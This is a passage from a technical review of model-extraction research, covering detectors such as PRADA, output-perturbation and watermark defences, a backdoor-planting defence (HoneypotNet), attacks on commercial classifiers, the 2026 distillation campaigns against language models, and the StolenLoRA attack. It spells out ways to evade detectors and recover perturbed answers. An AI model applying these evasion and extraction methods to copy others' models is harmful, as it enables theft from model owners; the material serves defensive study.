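Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, built a detector around a trace that early attacks leave behind. Papernot and colleagues' attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount, so many of its queries lie at almost the same distance from an earlier one. Distances between ordinary customers' images vary more smoothly and roughly follow a normal distribution. PRADA, which appeared at a conference in 2019, checks each customer's queries as follows:

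1. When the victim has classified a new image, measure the distance to the nearest stored image of the same class.
2. Record that distance, and store the new image too unless it is unusually close to one already stored.
3. After 100 distances, drop the extreme values and calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is near 1 for a normal distribution and lower for other shapes.
4. Raise an alarm if the statistic is below a threshold.

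On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, the first 100 of which were real images, and raised no false alarms. On traffic signs, it missed an attack with larger steps until Juuti and colleagues raised the threshold. At the higher threshold, many false alarms came from simulated customers who sent a series of pictures of one sign, as an approaching car would.

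An attacker can evade PRADA by adding dummy queries that make the distances between queries look normal. Juuti and colleagues calculated that this would take 3 to 10 dummy queries for each useful one. The true number may be higher, because they calculated only the distances needed, and several attempts to make images with those distances failed. An attacker can also evade PRADA by splitting the queries among enough accounts.

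An attacker who sends photographs or diffusion images may need neither trick, because separately made pictures don't lie at a fixed distance from each other. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs, after setting PRADA to accept 95% of honest queries. PRADA accepted 95.5% of the CIFAR-100 images that the attacker sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, but only 17.7% of the indoor scenes sent to a flower classifier.

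Mei and colleagues conclude that PRADA is also unsuitable against DFME, but they didn't test its detector on DFME's queries. About a seventh of those queries are copies of other queries, changed by around 0.001, which is the kind of pattern PRADA is designed to detect.

Mei and colleagues' own detector compares an account's latest 16 or 32 queries with the training data, using the average and spread of the victim's internal features for each class. If the gap is too large, the service returns a random label. Under this defence, a CIFAR-10 classifier kept its 94.3% accuracy, while the accuracy of copies made with Knockoff Nets, DFME and DFMS-HL fell from 87–91% to 10–12%. The method assumes that customers' images resemble the training data more than the attacker's images do. Diffusion-generated images of the victim's classes might break that assumption, but Mei and colleagues didn't test any.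 Each new account also starts with no query history, though they estimate that an attacker would need thousands of accounts.

### Looking for drift

Thesia and Suthar designed a detector for pictures that look harmless one at a time, and tested it on DiMEx, their own attack. Their Hybrid Stateful Ensemble makes two checks. In the first, several small models, each trained on part of the data, classify the image, and the service flags it if too few of them agree with the main model. The second check looks for steady movement from query to query. If $h_t$ is the main model's internal description of query $t$, and $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ is the change since the previous query, the drift score over the last $k$ queries is the average cosine between successive changes:

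$$S = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{v_{t-j}\cdot v_{t-j+1}}{\|v_{t-j}\|\,\|v_{t-j+1}\|}.$$

A search that keeps moving in one direction has a positive score.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | DiMEx's success rate | Accuracy lost by honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | none |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1 points |
| Agreement check only | 55.4% | 0.8 points |
| Drift check only | 41.2% | 0.5 points |
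| Both checks | 21.6% | 1.4 points |

This is weak evidence that the defence works in general. Thesia and Suthar tested it on one data set, against one attack, with an attacker who did not try to avoid it. They also don't define the success rate, and 84.9% doesn't match either of their final agreement scores for DiMEx on CIFAR-10 (83.1% with hard labels and 88.5% with soft ones).

Their reasoning about drift also has a gap. They expect a score near zero from customers whose queries are independent, but it should be about −0.5, because when one query lies far to one side, the change towards it and the change away from it point in roughly opposite directions. DiMEx sends batches of random variations on a single latent, so successive queries within a batch should also score about −0.5, and it is unclear what the drift check detected. There would be even less for the check to detect in an attack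 like Shi and colleagues', because the attacker makes all the images before the first query and can send them in any order.

### A limit on detection

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proved that defences which only analyse queries can't offer a general guarantee. The theorem covers models equivalent to a decision tree whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If a defence runs efficiently and lets honest customers use such a model freely, some efficient attack can copy the model without being caught.

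The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is very hard. The task is to recover a secret string of bits from many statements about whether chosen groups of the bits have an odd or even sum, when some of the statements are false. If this problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, an attacker can disguise useful queries so well that no efficient test distinguishes them from honest ones.

The theorem doesn't give the number of queries such an attack would need against a real image classifier, and a detector can still catch particular attacks such as DFME. It also doesn't cover defences that change the classifier's answers.

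### Changing the answers

Orekondy and colleagues also proposed a defence, called prediction poisoning, in 2019. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, describe it as a weighted average of the true answer $f(x)$ and a misleading one $\eta$:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\eta .$$

The service chooses $\eta$ so that the gradient used to train the substitute points as far as possible from the correct direction. It doesn't have the attacker's substitute, so it calculates the gradient on a network of its own. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) later replaced the rule of thumb for choosing $\eta$ with a provably optimal method for a similar goal.

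The weight $\alpha$ controls the trade-off between protection and honest users' accuracy. Suppose the true answer is 90% cat and 10% dog, and $\eta$ is 100% dog. With $\alpha=0.3$ the service returns 63% cat and 37% dog. This distorts the probabilities but keeps the right class, so an attacker who uses only the top class is unaffected. With $\alpha=0.5$ the service returns 45% cat and 55% dog, which misleads both the attacker and honest users.

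Kariyappa and Qureshi designed a defence called adaptive misinformation, which aims to keep answers accurate for legitimate users. It changes answers mainly for inputs that look unlike the training data, by mixing in the output of a second model trained to give the correct class a low probability. But some legitimate users' queries also look unusual. In tests reported in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 91.2%, then 89.1%, then 85.1% as the defence was strengthened.

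MisGUIDE, the 2024 defence by Gurve and colleagues, gives some suspicious queries a correct answer. A separate pre-trained network, fine-tuned on the victim's data, turns each query into a list of numbers $h$. The service then measures how far $h$ lies from the nearest class in the training data:

$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(h-\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance for class $c$. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the service returns random scores with probability $p$ and the true answer otherwise. Gurve and colleagues chose $p=0.7$. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

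| Model | No defence | Adaptive misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |
| DFME's copy, soft labels | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| DisGUIDE's copy, soft labels | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| DisGUIDE's copy, hard labels | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |

Both defences made the copies nearly useless, but adaptive misinformation lowered accuracy for honest users by 18.3 points, while MisGUIDE lowered it by 3.7. Gurve and colleagues conclude that MisGUIDE is the better defence. A fairer test would have used a milder setting of adaptive misinformation that lowered honest users' accuracy by the same amount as MisGUIDE, since *Black-Box Dissector* reports settings that lower it far less than 18.3 points.

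DFME and DisGUIDE are also easy targets for this kind of defence, because many of their generated images look nothing like the training data. Mei and colleagues report that adaptive misinformation was less effective against Knockoff Nets, which sends photographs, reducing a CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy only from 87.1% to 77.2%. The settings may have differed, but the contrast suggests that natural-looking queries make output defences less effective too.

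### Recovering the true answers

An attacker may be able to get around MisGUIDE easily because its answers are random. With $p=0.7$ and ten classes, the right class comes first about 37% of the time and each wrong one about 7% of the time. An attacker who sends the same image ten times and takes the most common answer should usually get the right class, though this takes ten times as many queries. The service could prevent this by storing and reusing its answer to each image, but the attacker could then send slightly altered copies. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes an existing attack that averages answers over altered copies.

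*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the service alters its answers. The defence keeps the top class unchanged and limits the total change in the probabilities to $\varepsilon$. The simpler version, ModelGuard-W, searches within those limits for the altered answer that differs most from the original.

Tang and colleagues also devised an attack on such defences. The attacker applies the same alteration to many possible true answers and records the results in a table. For each answer $\hat y$ that the service returns, the attacker looks up all the true answers $y$ that would have produced it and averages them:

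$$\tilde y = \mathbb{E}\,[\,y \mid \hat y\,].$$

The second version, ModelGuard-S, is designed to leave as much uncertainty as possible about the true answer, even for an attacker with a perfect table of which true answers lead to which outputs. Suppose the service returns 70% cat and 30% dog. If only a true answer of 90% and 10% leads to that output, the attacker recovers the true answer exactly. But if the service returns 70% and 30% for every picture it considers more likely to be a cat, the attacker learns only the average of those answers.

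A full table would be impossibly large, so Tang and colleagues also made a partial version of the attack that considers only answers near the true one. Gurve and colleagues cite results for ModelGuard against an attacker using Knockoff Nets queries, but don't say which version of the defence was used. The copy reached 75.1% when the attacker trained on the altered probabilities, 85.6% with the partial table attack, and 83.5% when the attacker ignored the probabilities and kept only the top class. ModelGuard never changes the top class, so an attacker can always get a copy as good as a hard-label attack would produce.

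*QUEEN* (2024) names D-DAE, a recovery attack, as one of the two greatest threats to its defence. Researchers have since tested output controls on LoRA adapters, including a defence that uses two adapters.

### Raising the price

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), by Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, describes a defence that gives correct answers but makes each customer's computer solve a puzzle before receiving one. The puzzles get harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model. Dziedzic and colleagues report that this at most doubled the computation for ordinary users and multiplied it by up to 100 for attackers.

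The scheme depends on identifying which queries reveal a lot, so it may place little burden on typical pictures of the victim's classes, such as those from a diffusion model. It also deters small attacks less, because a hundredfold increase in the burden matters much more for DFME's 20 million queries than for the 5,000 that Shi and colleagues used.

Attackers can also divide their queries among many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the extra accounts less useful, but it is for models that generate text or images, which use random numbers to produce each response. The service reuses random numbers for similar requests from different accounts, so their responses overlap, while each account still gets independent responses to its own requests. In the simplest version, an attacker with 50 accounts learns no more than an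 attacker with one. This wouldn't protect an ordinary classifier, which uses no random numbers and gives every account the same answer to the same image.

### Proving theft

A watermark is behaviour that the owner trains into a model so they can recognise a copy. In a simple version, the model gives a chosen wrong answer to images containing a secret pattern. An attacker's queries will almost never contain the pattern, so the copy may not learn the behaviour.

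In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020), Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained the victim to use the same internal features for watermarked and ordinary images, so that a copy which learns the task tends to learn the watermark too. They could identify a copy with 95% confidence using fewer than 100 queries, and the victim lost less than 0.81 points of accuracy on average. But they assumed that the attacker queries with the victim's training images or others from the same task. Synthetic images may not activate the shared features in the same way, so these results don't show that the watermark would survive in a copy made with DFME or Stable Diffusion.

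Dataset inference, introduced by Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) in *Dataset Inference*, needs no watermark. A classifier tends to place its training examples further from its decision boundaries than new examples of the same kind. A copy inherits some of this tendency from the victim, even if the attacker never saw the training data. The owner measures these distances in the suspected copy, for training examples and for new ones, and tests whether they differ. The method identified stolen models with over 99% confidence while revealing only 50 training examples. It is more promising than watermarking for copies made with synthetic queries, since the attacker's images don't have to contain or activate anything in particular. But the copy must reproduce the victim's boundaries near the training data, and a poor copy may not.

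HoneypotNet (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tries to sabotage the copy. The owner replaces the victim's last layer with one that gives slightly poisoned answers, and adjusts that layer by repeatedly training a stand-in copy on its answers. A real copy then learns a backdoor, so adding a particular pattern to any image makes the copy choose a class picked by the owner. The attacker's queries don't need to contain the pattern, because the pattern exploits a weakness that the copy would partly have anyway. The owner can use the backdoor to prove theft or to make the copy fail. The published tests used attacks that send real photographs, so it is again unknown whether the backdoor would survive fully synthetic queries.

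Ordinary watermarks detect theft but don't prevent it, as Wang, Wu and Huang (2024) point out in *Defense against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking*. Such watermarks also don't help if the owner can't query the copy. Tang and colleagues note that a thief may keep the copy private or use it only to prepare attacks on the original.

### How defences fare across attacks

Researchers usually test a defence against a few attacks of their own choosing. The 2022 survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* found no comprehensive comparison of defences. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still describes the field as fragmented.

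How well a defence protects an image classifier can depend greatly on the attack. Mei and colleagues tested MeCo, which defends against data-free attacks by randomly altering the inputs. On handwritten digits, it reduced the accuracy of DFME's copy from 98.9% to 80.0%. But the copy made by DFMS-HL, an attack that uses only labels, reached 98.4% with the defence and 98.0% without it.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, with six attacks and ten defences. It concerns language models that write text, so its results may not carry over to classifiers. In the defence tests, the attacker sent 1,000 queries to a 72-billion-parameter model and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the responses.

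Detection depended on how the attacker made the queries. Two detectors flagged all 20 batches of questions that one attack built from templates and follow-ups. Another attack drew its questions from a fixed collection of mostly real user requests, and of its 20 batches, one of these detectors flagged none and the other flagged one. A third detector, PRADA, flagged none of the first attack's batches, one of the second's, and one of only four honest batches.

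Defences that alter the responses had small and inconsistent effects. One of them, antidistillation sampling, lowered a copy's average accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8% under one attack but raised it from 57.7% to 58.3% under another.

Ownership tests did no better. Liu and colleagues found that watermarks often left no clear trace in the copy. One watermark detector gave a p-value of about 0.00000003, normally overwhelming evidence of copying, for a model trained on watermarked responses, but it gave almost the same value for a model trained on unwatermarked ones. The low p-value therefore doesn't show that the watermark had passed to the copy. Another test, which compares the suspect model's answers with the victim model's, generally scored unrelated models higher than stolen ones, though the comparison included only seven models.

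Attackers can weaken some of these watermarks further by rewriting the responses before training a copy on them, but this makes the copy less accurate. When Liu and colleagues translated watermarked responses into French and back, the copy's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 48.6% with one watermark and from 60.3% to 48.9% with another.

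## How far the published results apply to real services

Researchers tested most of these attacks and defences on classifiers they had trained themselves, usually on small public image datasets. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour and examined the 47 that attack image classifiers. CIFAR-10 was a target in 38 of these, and all but two used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Only eight used CIFAR-100, on which several data-free attacks did much worse. None attacked a vision transformer, though vision transformers are among the most accurate networks on CIFAR-10.

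Few of these attacks can be compared with each other. A quarter of the 24 combinations of attacker knowledge have no published attack, and more than half have at most three. At most 11 papers cover the most studied combination, in which the attacker sends unrelated photographs, sees only labels and uses a different architecture from the victim's. The least studied attackers have photographs of the kind of thing the victim classifies, but not from the victim's own collection. Oliynyk and colleagues think this may be the most practical case, and the 2023 attack on Clarifai was of this type.

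Missing details about pre-training make comparisons harder still. Of the 47 papers, 29 don't report which weights the substitute started from, and only seven report whether the victim was pre-trained. Suppose two attacks each use 5,000 queries, and one reaches 85% accuracy while the other reaches 75%. If the first substitute started from ImageNet weights and the second from random ones, the gap may have nothing to do with the choice of queries. The first substitute could already distinguish dogs from trucks, and needed the victim's answers mainly to learn the names of the classes. The victim's starting weights matter too, as Atli and colleagues found when they attacked victims trained from scratch.

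Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that every paper state what data the attacker has, what the victim returns, both architectures, the query budget, and which models started from pre-trained weights. If the attacker needs the victim to label a validation set, those queries should count towards the budget. Papers should compare new attacks with earlier ones that assume the same knowledge, and report how often the two models agree as well as the task accuracy of each. Researchers should also test harder tasks, publish negative results, and try their attacks both on real services and on fixed victims that let others repeat the work.

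### Attacks compared at fixed budgets

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for graph neural networks in *GraphIP-Bench*. These models classify items using both their features and their links to other items, such as research papers linked by citations. The researchers ran 12 attacks, three of them data-free, on ten public graphs. They ran each attack three times, with the same five query budgets, the largest 20 times the smallest.

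The data-free attacks did about as well as the others on most graphs. On the three graphs chosen to be larger or less regular, they were typically within 5 points of the best attacks that used real data. The main exception was a label-only attack on two graphs of products that people buy together. The table shows agreement with the victim on one of those graphs, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

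| Attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| MEA4, real data | 38.4% ± 13.4 | 83.7% ± 4.3 |
| Realistic, real data | 64.5% ± 33.7 | 67.0% ± 44.8 |
| DFEA_I, data-free, soft labels | 67.5% ± 12.4 | 55.8% ± 28.2 |
| DFEA_II, data-free, hard labels | 43.9% ± 8.1 | 28.4% ± 20.5 |
| DFEA_III, data-free, hard labels, two substitutes | 72.9% ± 5.5 | 82.1% ± 2.8 |

DFEA_III was the best of the 12 attacks at the smallest query budget and nearly the best at the largest. DFEA_II scored exactly the same with a tenth of the largest budget as with all of it, so the extra queries apparently did not improve it. Because there were only three runs and the results varied widely, most of the other differences in the table could be due to chance.

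The published results do not show that data-free attacks on image classifiers can also match attacks that use real data at equal budgets. The standard victim was a small network with 16 hidden units per layer. Zhao, Shen and colleagues suggest that data-free attacks do well where synthetic queries cover all the classes, but on CIFAR-10 that coverage took millions of queries. Fixed budgets make attacks comparable, but the researchers were still attacking their own models.

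### Commercial classifiers after 2017

In the early tests on Amazon, BigML and MetaMind, researchers attacked models they had trained on those services themselves. Later researchers also attacked commercial models that companies had trained. In the broadest test, *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and Pang (2023) attacked services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++ that recognise emotions in faces or classify the sentiment of a text. They sent images or texts from public data sets, trained substitutes on the returned scores, and measured the substitutes' agreement with the services on a held-out fifth of each data set.

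On one set of faces, the copies' agreement with the original services ranged from 63.5% for Amazon's to 84.0% for Microsoft's. Part of the difference may come from the labels, since Amazon's service uses eight emotions and the others generally use seven. High agreement on one set of faces didn't mean the copy classified emotions well. The copy of Amazon's service agreed with it most on photographs of people who had been told to exaggerate their expressions, but its task accuracy was lowest on those photographs, and it didn't work well on other sets.

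The table collects these results with the main earlier ones.

| Test | Service | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correia-Silva and colleagues, 2018 | Microsoft, emotions | 3.42 million mixed photographs | 97.3% relative accuracy |
| Correia-Silva and colleagues, 2018 | Microsoft, emotions | 65,660 photographs of faces | 100.9% relative accuracy |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2020 | Azure, tutorial digit classifier | 20 million generated images | 98.35% of altered images misclassified |
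| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Clarifai, unsafe images | 1,800 photographs | 95.1% agreement |
| Liang and colleagues, 2023 | Amazon, emotions | Photographs of faces | 63.5% agreement |
| Liang and colleagues, 2023 | Microsoft, emotions | Photographs of faces | 84.0% agreement |

All the attacks on companies' own products used real photographs. The only attack on a real service that used generated images targeted a digit classifier from a tutorial, and digits are the easiest task in this literature. These tests are therefore good evidence that someone with suitable photographs can copy a commercial classifier at least roughly, but they provide little evidence about data-free attacks.

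Data-free attacks may also be harder against commercial services, which reject images of random noise, according to Liang and colleagues. Laboratory tests leave out this obstacle. DFME's generator starts out producing something close to noise, so it might get no usable answers from which to improve. An attacker using Stable Diffusion would probably avoid this problem, because the model's images look like photographs from the start.

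Several techniques that had worked well on laboratory victims helped less on the commercial services. Choosing queries by the substitute's uncertainty gave only marginal gains and sometimes made the substitute worse. Training on unlabelled images as well as the victim's answers helped, but less than Jagielski and colleagues had found. Adding adversarial examples to the queries either barely improved the substitute's agreement with the victim or reduced it. The substitute's architecture mattered less than earlier papers had suggested, and pre-training mattered more than model size. Rounding the returned scores weakened the attacks but didn't stop them.

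Liang and colleagues also studied the same services over time, using more than 1.7 million queries sent to them between 2020 and 2022. They found that updates to the services' models affected attack results, and raised the possibility that providers had invested too little in protection. Updates are a particular problem for slow attacks. DFME's queries could take weeks, and if the provider replaced the model partway through, the substitute would be trained on the outputs of two different models.

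In a survey of practitioners cited by Oliynyk and colleagues, the most common answer was that outsiders couldn't query the model at all. The second most common was that they could make unlimited queries, but some respondents allowed fewer than 1,000, or even fewer than 100. Data-free attacks on CIFAR-10 usually need more than 100 queries for every image in the victim's training set, and Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that such attacks don't appear to be a practical threat to complex tasks. The diffusion attacks have since greatly reduced the number of queries, but mostly on tasks with ordinary pictures.

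### Is it cheaper than labelling the data?

An attacker pays the victim for labels and then trains a model on them. The obvious alternative is to pay people for the labels and train the same model, so the cost of training largely cancels out. Extraction is the cheaper option when

$$\text{queries} \times \text{price per query} \;<\; \text{images} \times \text{price per human label}.$$

Getting the 1,800 labels for the attack on Clarifai cost $2.16, or 0.12 cents per image. A person earning $10 an hour would have to label more than 8,000 images an hour to match that price. The total saving is small, though, because the attack needed so few labels.

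DFME looks much worse, since its 20 million queries would cost $5,000 at Oracle's price. According to *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Amazon charged $1,300 per million queries for a prediction service, and at that price they would cost $26,000. For anyone who already had CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, paying for labels would cost less than using DFME if each label cost under 10 cents (52 cents at Amazon's price). It would also produce a better classifier, since DFME's copy was less accurate than its victim, which had trained on the true labels.

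An attacker without suitable images can generate them with a diffusion model. Shi and colleagues' substitute was already within seven or eight points of DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 before the first query. The benefit of DFME's 20 million queries should therefore be judged by those remaining points.

These sums leave out the attacker's failed runs, the search for good settings and the cost of training a generator. They also leave out the owner's costs beyond labelling, such as collecting the data and deciding what to build. Oliynyk and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how to estimate the price of creating a model from scratch, so there is no reliable figure for how much an attacker saves. They also cite evidence that an attacker who wants only some of the model's classes gets a better copy from the same number of queries.

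Extraction should save an attacker the most when labels need an expert, as with medical scans. But attacks that use unrelated or generated images as queries have done badly against classifiers of unusual images, such as the retinal scans in the Knockoff Nets tests. So far, synthetic attacks work best against classifiers of everyday objects, for which labels are cheap and good public classifiers already exist.

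### The 2026 campaigns against language models

The strongest evidence that companies find copying worthwhile comes from language models. In 2026, two American developers and several US agencies accused Chinese companies of sending large numbers of requests to American models and training their own models on the responses.

| Report | Accused | Scale, as stated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
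| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| US agencies, September | Those three, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges |
| OpenAI, September | People working for Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's public product plans. Anthropic also says that MiniMax moved nearly half its requests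 to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The agencies' figures are in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). They date the campaigns back to at least late 2024, describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, and say that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Some details are inconsistent. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until September 2025. DeepSeek also accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, which is a small share if distillation was the core of its strategy, though it may have relied more on other developers' models.

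OpenAI's case concerned the model's working notes, which users don't normally see and which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls protected reasoning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign. OpenAI published no technical evidence linking the campaign to Moonshot, and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons. CyberScoop had asked Moonshot for comment.

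China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, it said that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique. This reply came from the government, not the companies. The accusers also have their own interests, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies and Anthropic used its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports.

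Even so, the reports make the motive plausible. The agencies say that copying makes development faster and cheaper, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the data obtained this way. The reports also suggest that a determined company can send a very large number of requests before anyone stops it. Anthropic's total of 16 million exchanges is close to DFME's 20 million queries, so a number that large is possible in practice, at least when the target is a leading language model, though a classifier would rarely justify the same effort.

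The reports are much weaker evidence on whether copying a classifier would work. A classifier returns no reasoning, and a hard label from a ten-class classifier only picks one of ten names. A language model's response can run to hundreds of words and include the steps that led to the answer, which seem to help in training a copy. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) summarises a later OpenAI test in which models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it.

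The accused companies already had capable models and were allegedly trying to improve them at coding and other skills rather than copy the victim's model, so agreement with the victim hardly matters to them. None of the reports measures how much the responses improved their models. The improvement may have been limited, since Oliynyk and colleagues cite a study in which open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but remained much less accurate about facts. Useful queries were also easier to find in these campaigns, because anyone can write a useful coding question, whereas an attacker with no images has to find inputs that reveal where a classifier draws its boundaries.

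## The first attack on LoRA-adapted classifiers, 2025

Most of the victims so far were private networks, and the attacker had to copy everything they did. Many developers now download a public model, keep its weights fixed and train only a small addition for their own task. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) introduced an attack on classifiers built this way in *StolenLoRA* and called it LoRA extraction. The attacker also downloads a public model and uses the victim's answers to train a replacement for the private addition.

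### How LoRA works

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation for language models such as GPT-3, which takes 350 GB to store. Ordinary fine-tuning produces another model of that size for every task.

A layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx .$$

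If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the change. $A$ turns the $k$ input numbers into $r$ numbers, and $B$ produces $d$ outputs from these. With a rank of 4, the adapter can respond to only four combinations of the inputs at each matrix.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the product is zero and the network behaves exactly like the public model. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. After training, the developer can add the scaled product to $W$, and the adapted network runs as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices per layer of GPT-3 at rank 4, which gave an adapter of about 35 MB.

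Wang and colleagues attacked image classifiers built on ViT-Base. This is a vision transformer, a type of network that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image into patches and passes them through 12 layers, describing each patch with 768 numbers. The whole network has about 86 million weights. Each layer includes a query matrix and a value matrix, which help determine how the patches influence each other. Suppose the developer puts rank-4 adapters on these two matrices in every layer:

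- Each full matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights.
- Its adapter has 4 × 768 + 768 × 4 = 6,144 weights.
- Two adapters in each of 12 layers have 2 × 12 × 6,144 = 147,456 weights.

The general formula in *ALoRE* (2024) gives the same total, which is about 0.17% of the network.

Both the adapter and the model's last layer are private, because the developer has to replace the public model's last layer with one for the new classes. For 200 bird species, this layer has 768 × 200 weights and 200 biases, or 153,800 numbers, slightly more than the adapter. The attacker has to learn this layer too, although Wang and colleagues' formulas don't list it separately.

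### What the attacker optimises

Write $\hat\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the weights of the attacker's public model and $\Delta\hat\theta$ for the attacker's adapter. The attacker keeps the base fixed and looks for the adapter that minimises

$$\min_{\Delta\hat\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D\big(f(x),\,\hat f(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the victim, $\hat f$ is the attacker's base with its adapter, $x$ is an image from the victim's task, and $D$ measures how much the two outputs differ. Only the outputs have to match, so the attacker's $A$ and $B$ may look nothing like the victim's.

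In the identical-backbone setting, the attacker knows which public model the victim started from and uses the same one. In the cross-backbone setting, the attacker uses a different one.

### Making the images

The attacker needs the names of the victim's classes but no real images. For each class, a language model (GPT-4o mini) writes many different prompts by filling in a template with a subject, background, angle or pose, lighting, and style. For the indigo bunting, a blue songbird, a prompt might describe the bird on a fence post in a meadow, from the side, in morning light, as a wildlife photograph. SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, then makes one image from each prompt. It needs 4 steps per image, compared with about 40 for the standard version, so generating thousands of images takes fairly little compute.

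The simpler version of the attack, StolenLoRA-Rand, sends these images to the victim and trains the adapter on the answers. It uses the same basic method as the other attacks with diffusion images, but with better prompts and a public base model that suits the task.

### Choosing which images to send

The other version, StolenLoRA-DSL, tries not to spend queries on images that the substitute already classifies well. (DSL stands for disagreement-based semi-supervised learning.) It works as follows:

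1. Generate ten images per class, label each with the class in its prompt, and train a first substitute without querying the victim.
2. Generate 1.5 times as many new images as the round's query allowance.
3. Run each new image through the substitute. If the substitute names the class in the prompt with at least 95% confidence, accept that class as the label. Otherwise, put the image in an uncertain pool.
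4. Send the victim the images in the pool on which the substitute is least confident, up to the round's allowance.
5. Train on the accepted images and the victim's answers, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the attacker is allowed 1,000 queries and so generates 1,500 images. For one image of an indigo bunting, the substitute assigns 60% to indigo bunting and 40% to blue grosbeak, a similar bird. It predicts the right class, but its confidence is too low, so the image goes into the uncertain pool. If that pool contains 1,200 images, the attacker sends the victim the 1,000 with the lowest confidence, probably including this one. The victim might return 20% bunting and 80% grosbeak, perhaps because SDXL-Turbo drew the wrong beak. The attacker then trains the substitute on the victim's output instead of the class in the prompt.

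If the substitute had given the image 97% for bunting, the attacker would have accepted the prompt's label and never learned that the victim's label was different. If it had given 97% for grosbeak, the image would have entered the pool but ranked near the end, and the attacker would probably have discarded it. Despite the method's name, the rule tends to drop the images on which the substitute disagrees with the prompt with the highest confidence.

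The selection is also fairly mild, because with only 1.5 candidates per query, the rule can discard at most a third of them. If the substitute confidently accepts at least 500 of the 1,500 images, the attacker sends every uncertain one and the ranking has no effect.

### Refining the labels

During training, the attacker also adjusts the labels themselves. If $q$ is an image's current label, written as a list of probabilities, and $p$ is the substitute's latest prediction, the new label is

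$$q \leftarrow \mu q + (1-\mu)\,p .$$

If $\mu = 0.9$, the label is 20% bunting and 80% grosbeak, and the prediction is 50% for each, then the new label is 23% bunting and 77% grosbeak.

The formula matches one in *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), a method for training on data with many wrong labels, and Wang and colleagues call the step "SAT" in one place. When 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels were random, the 2020 method reached 92.6% test accuracy, while ordinary training with early stopping reached 81.8%.

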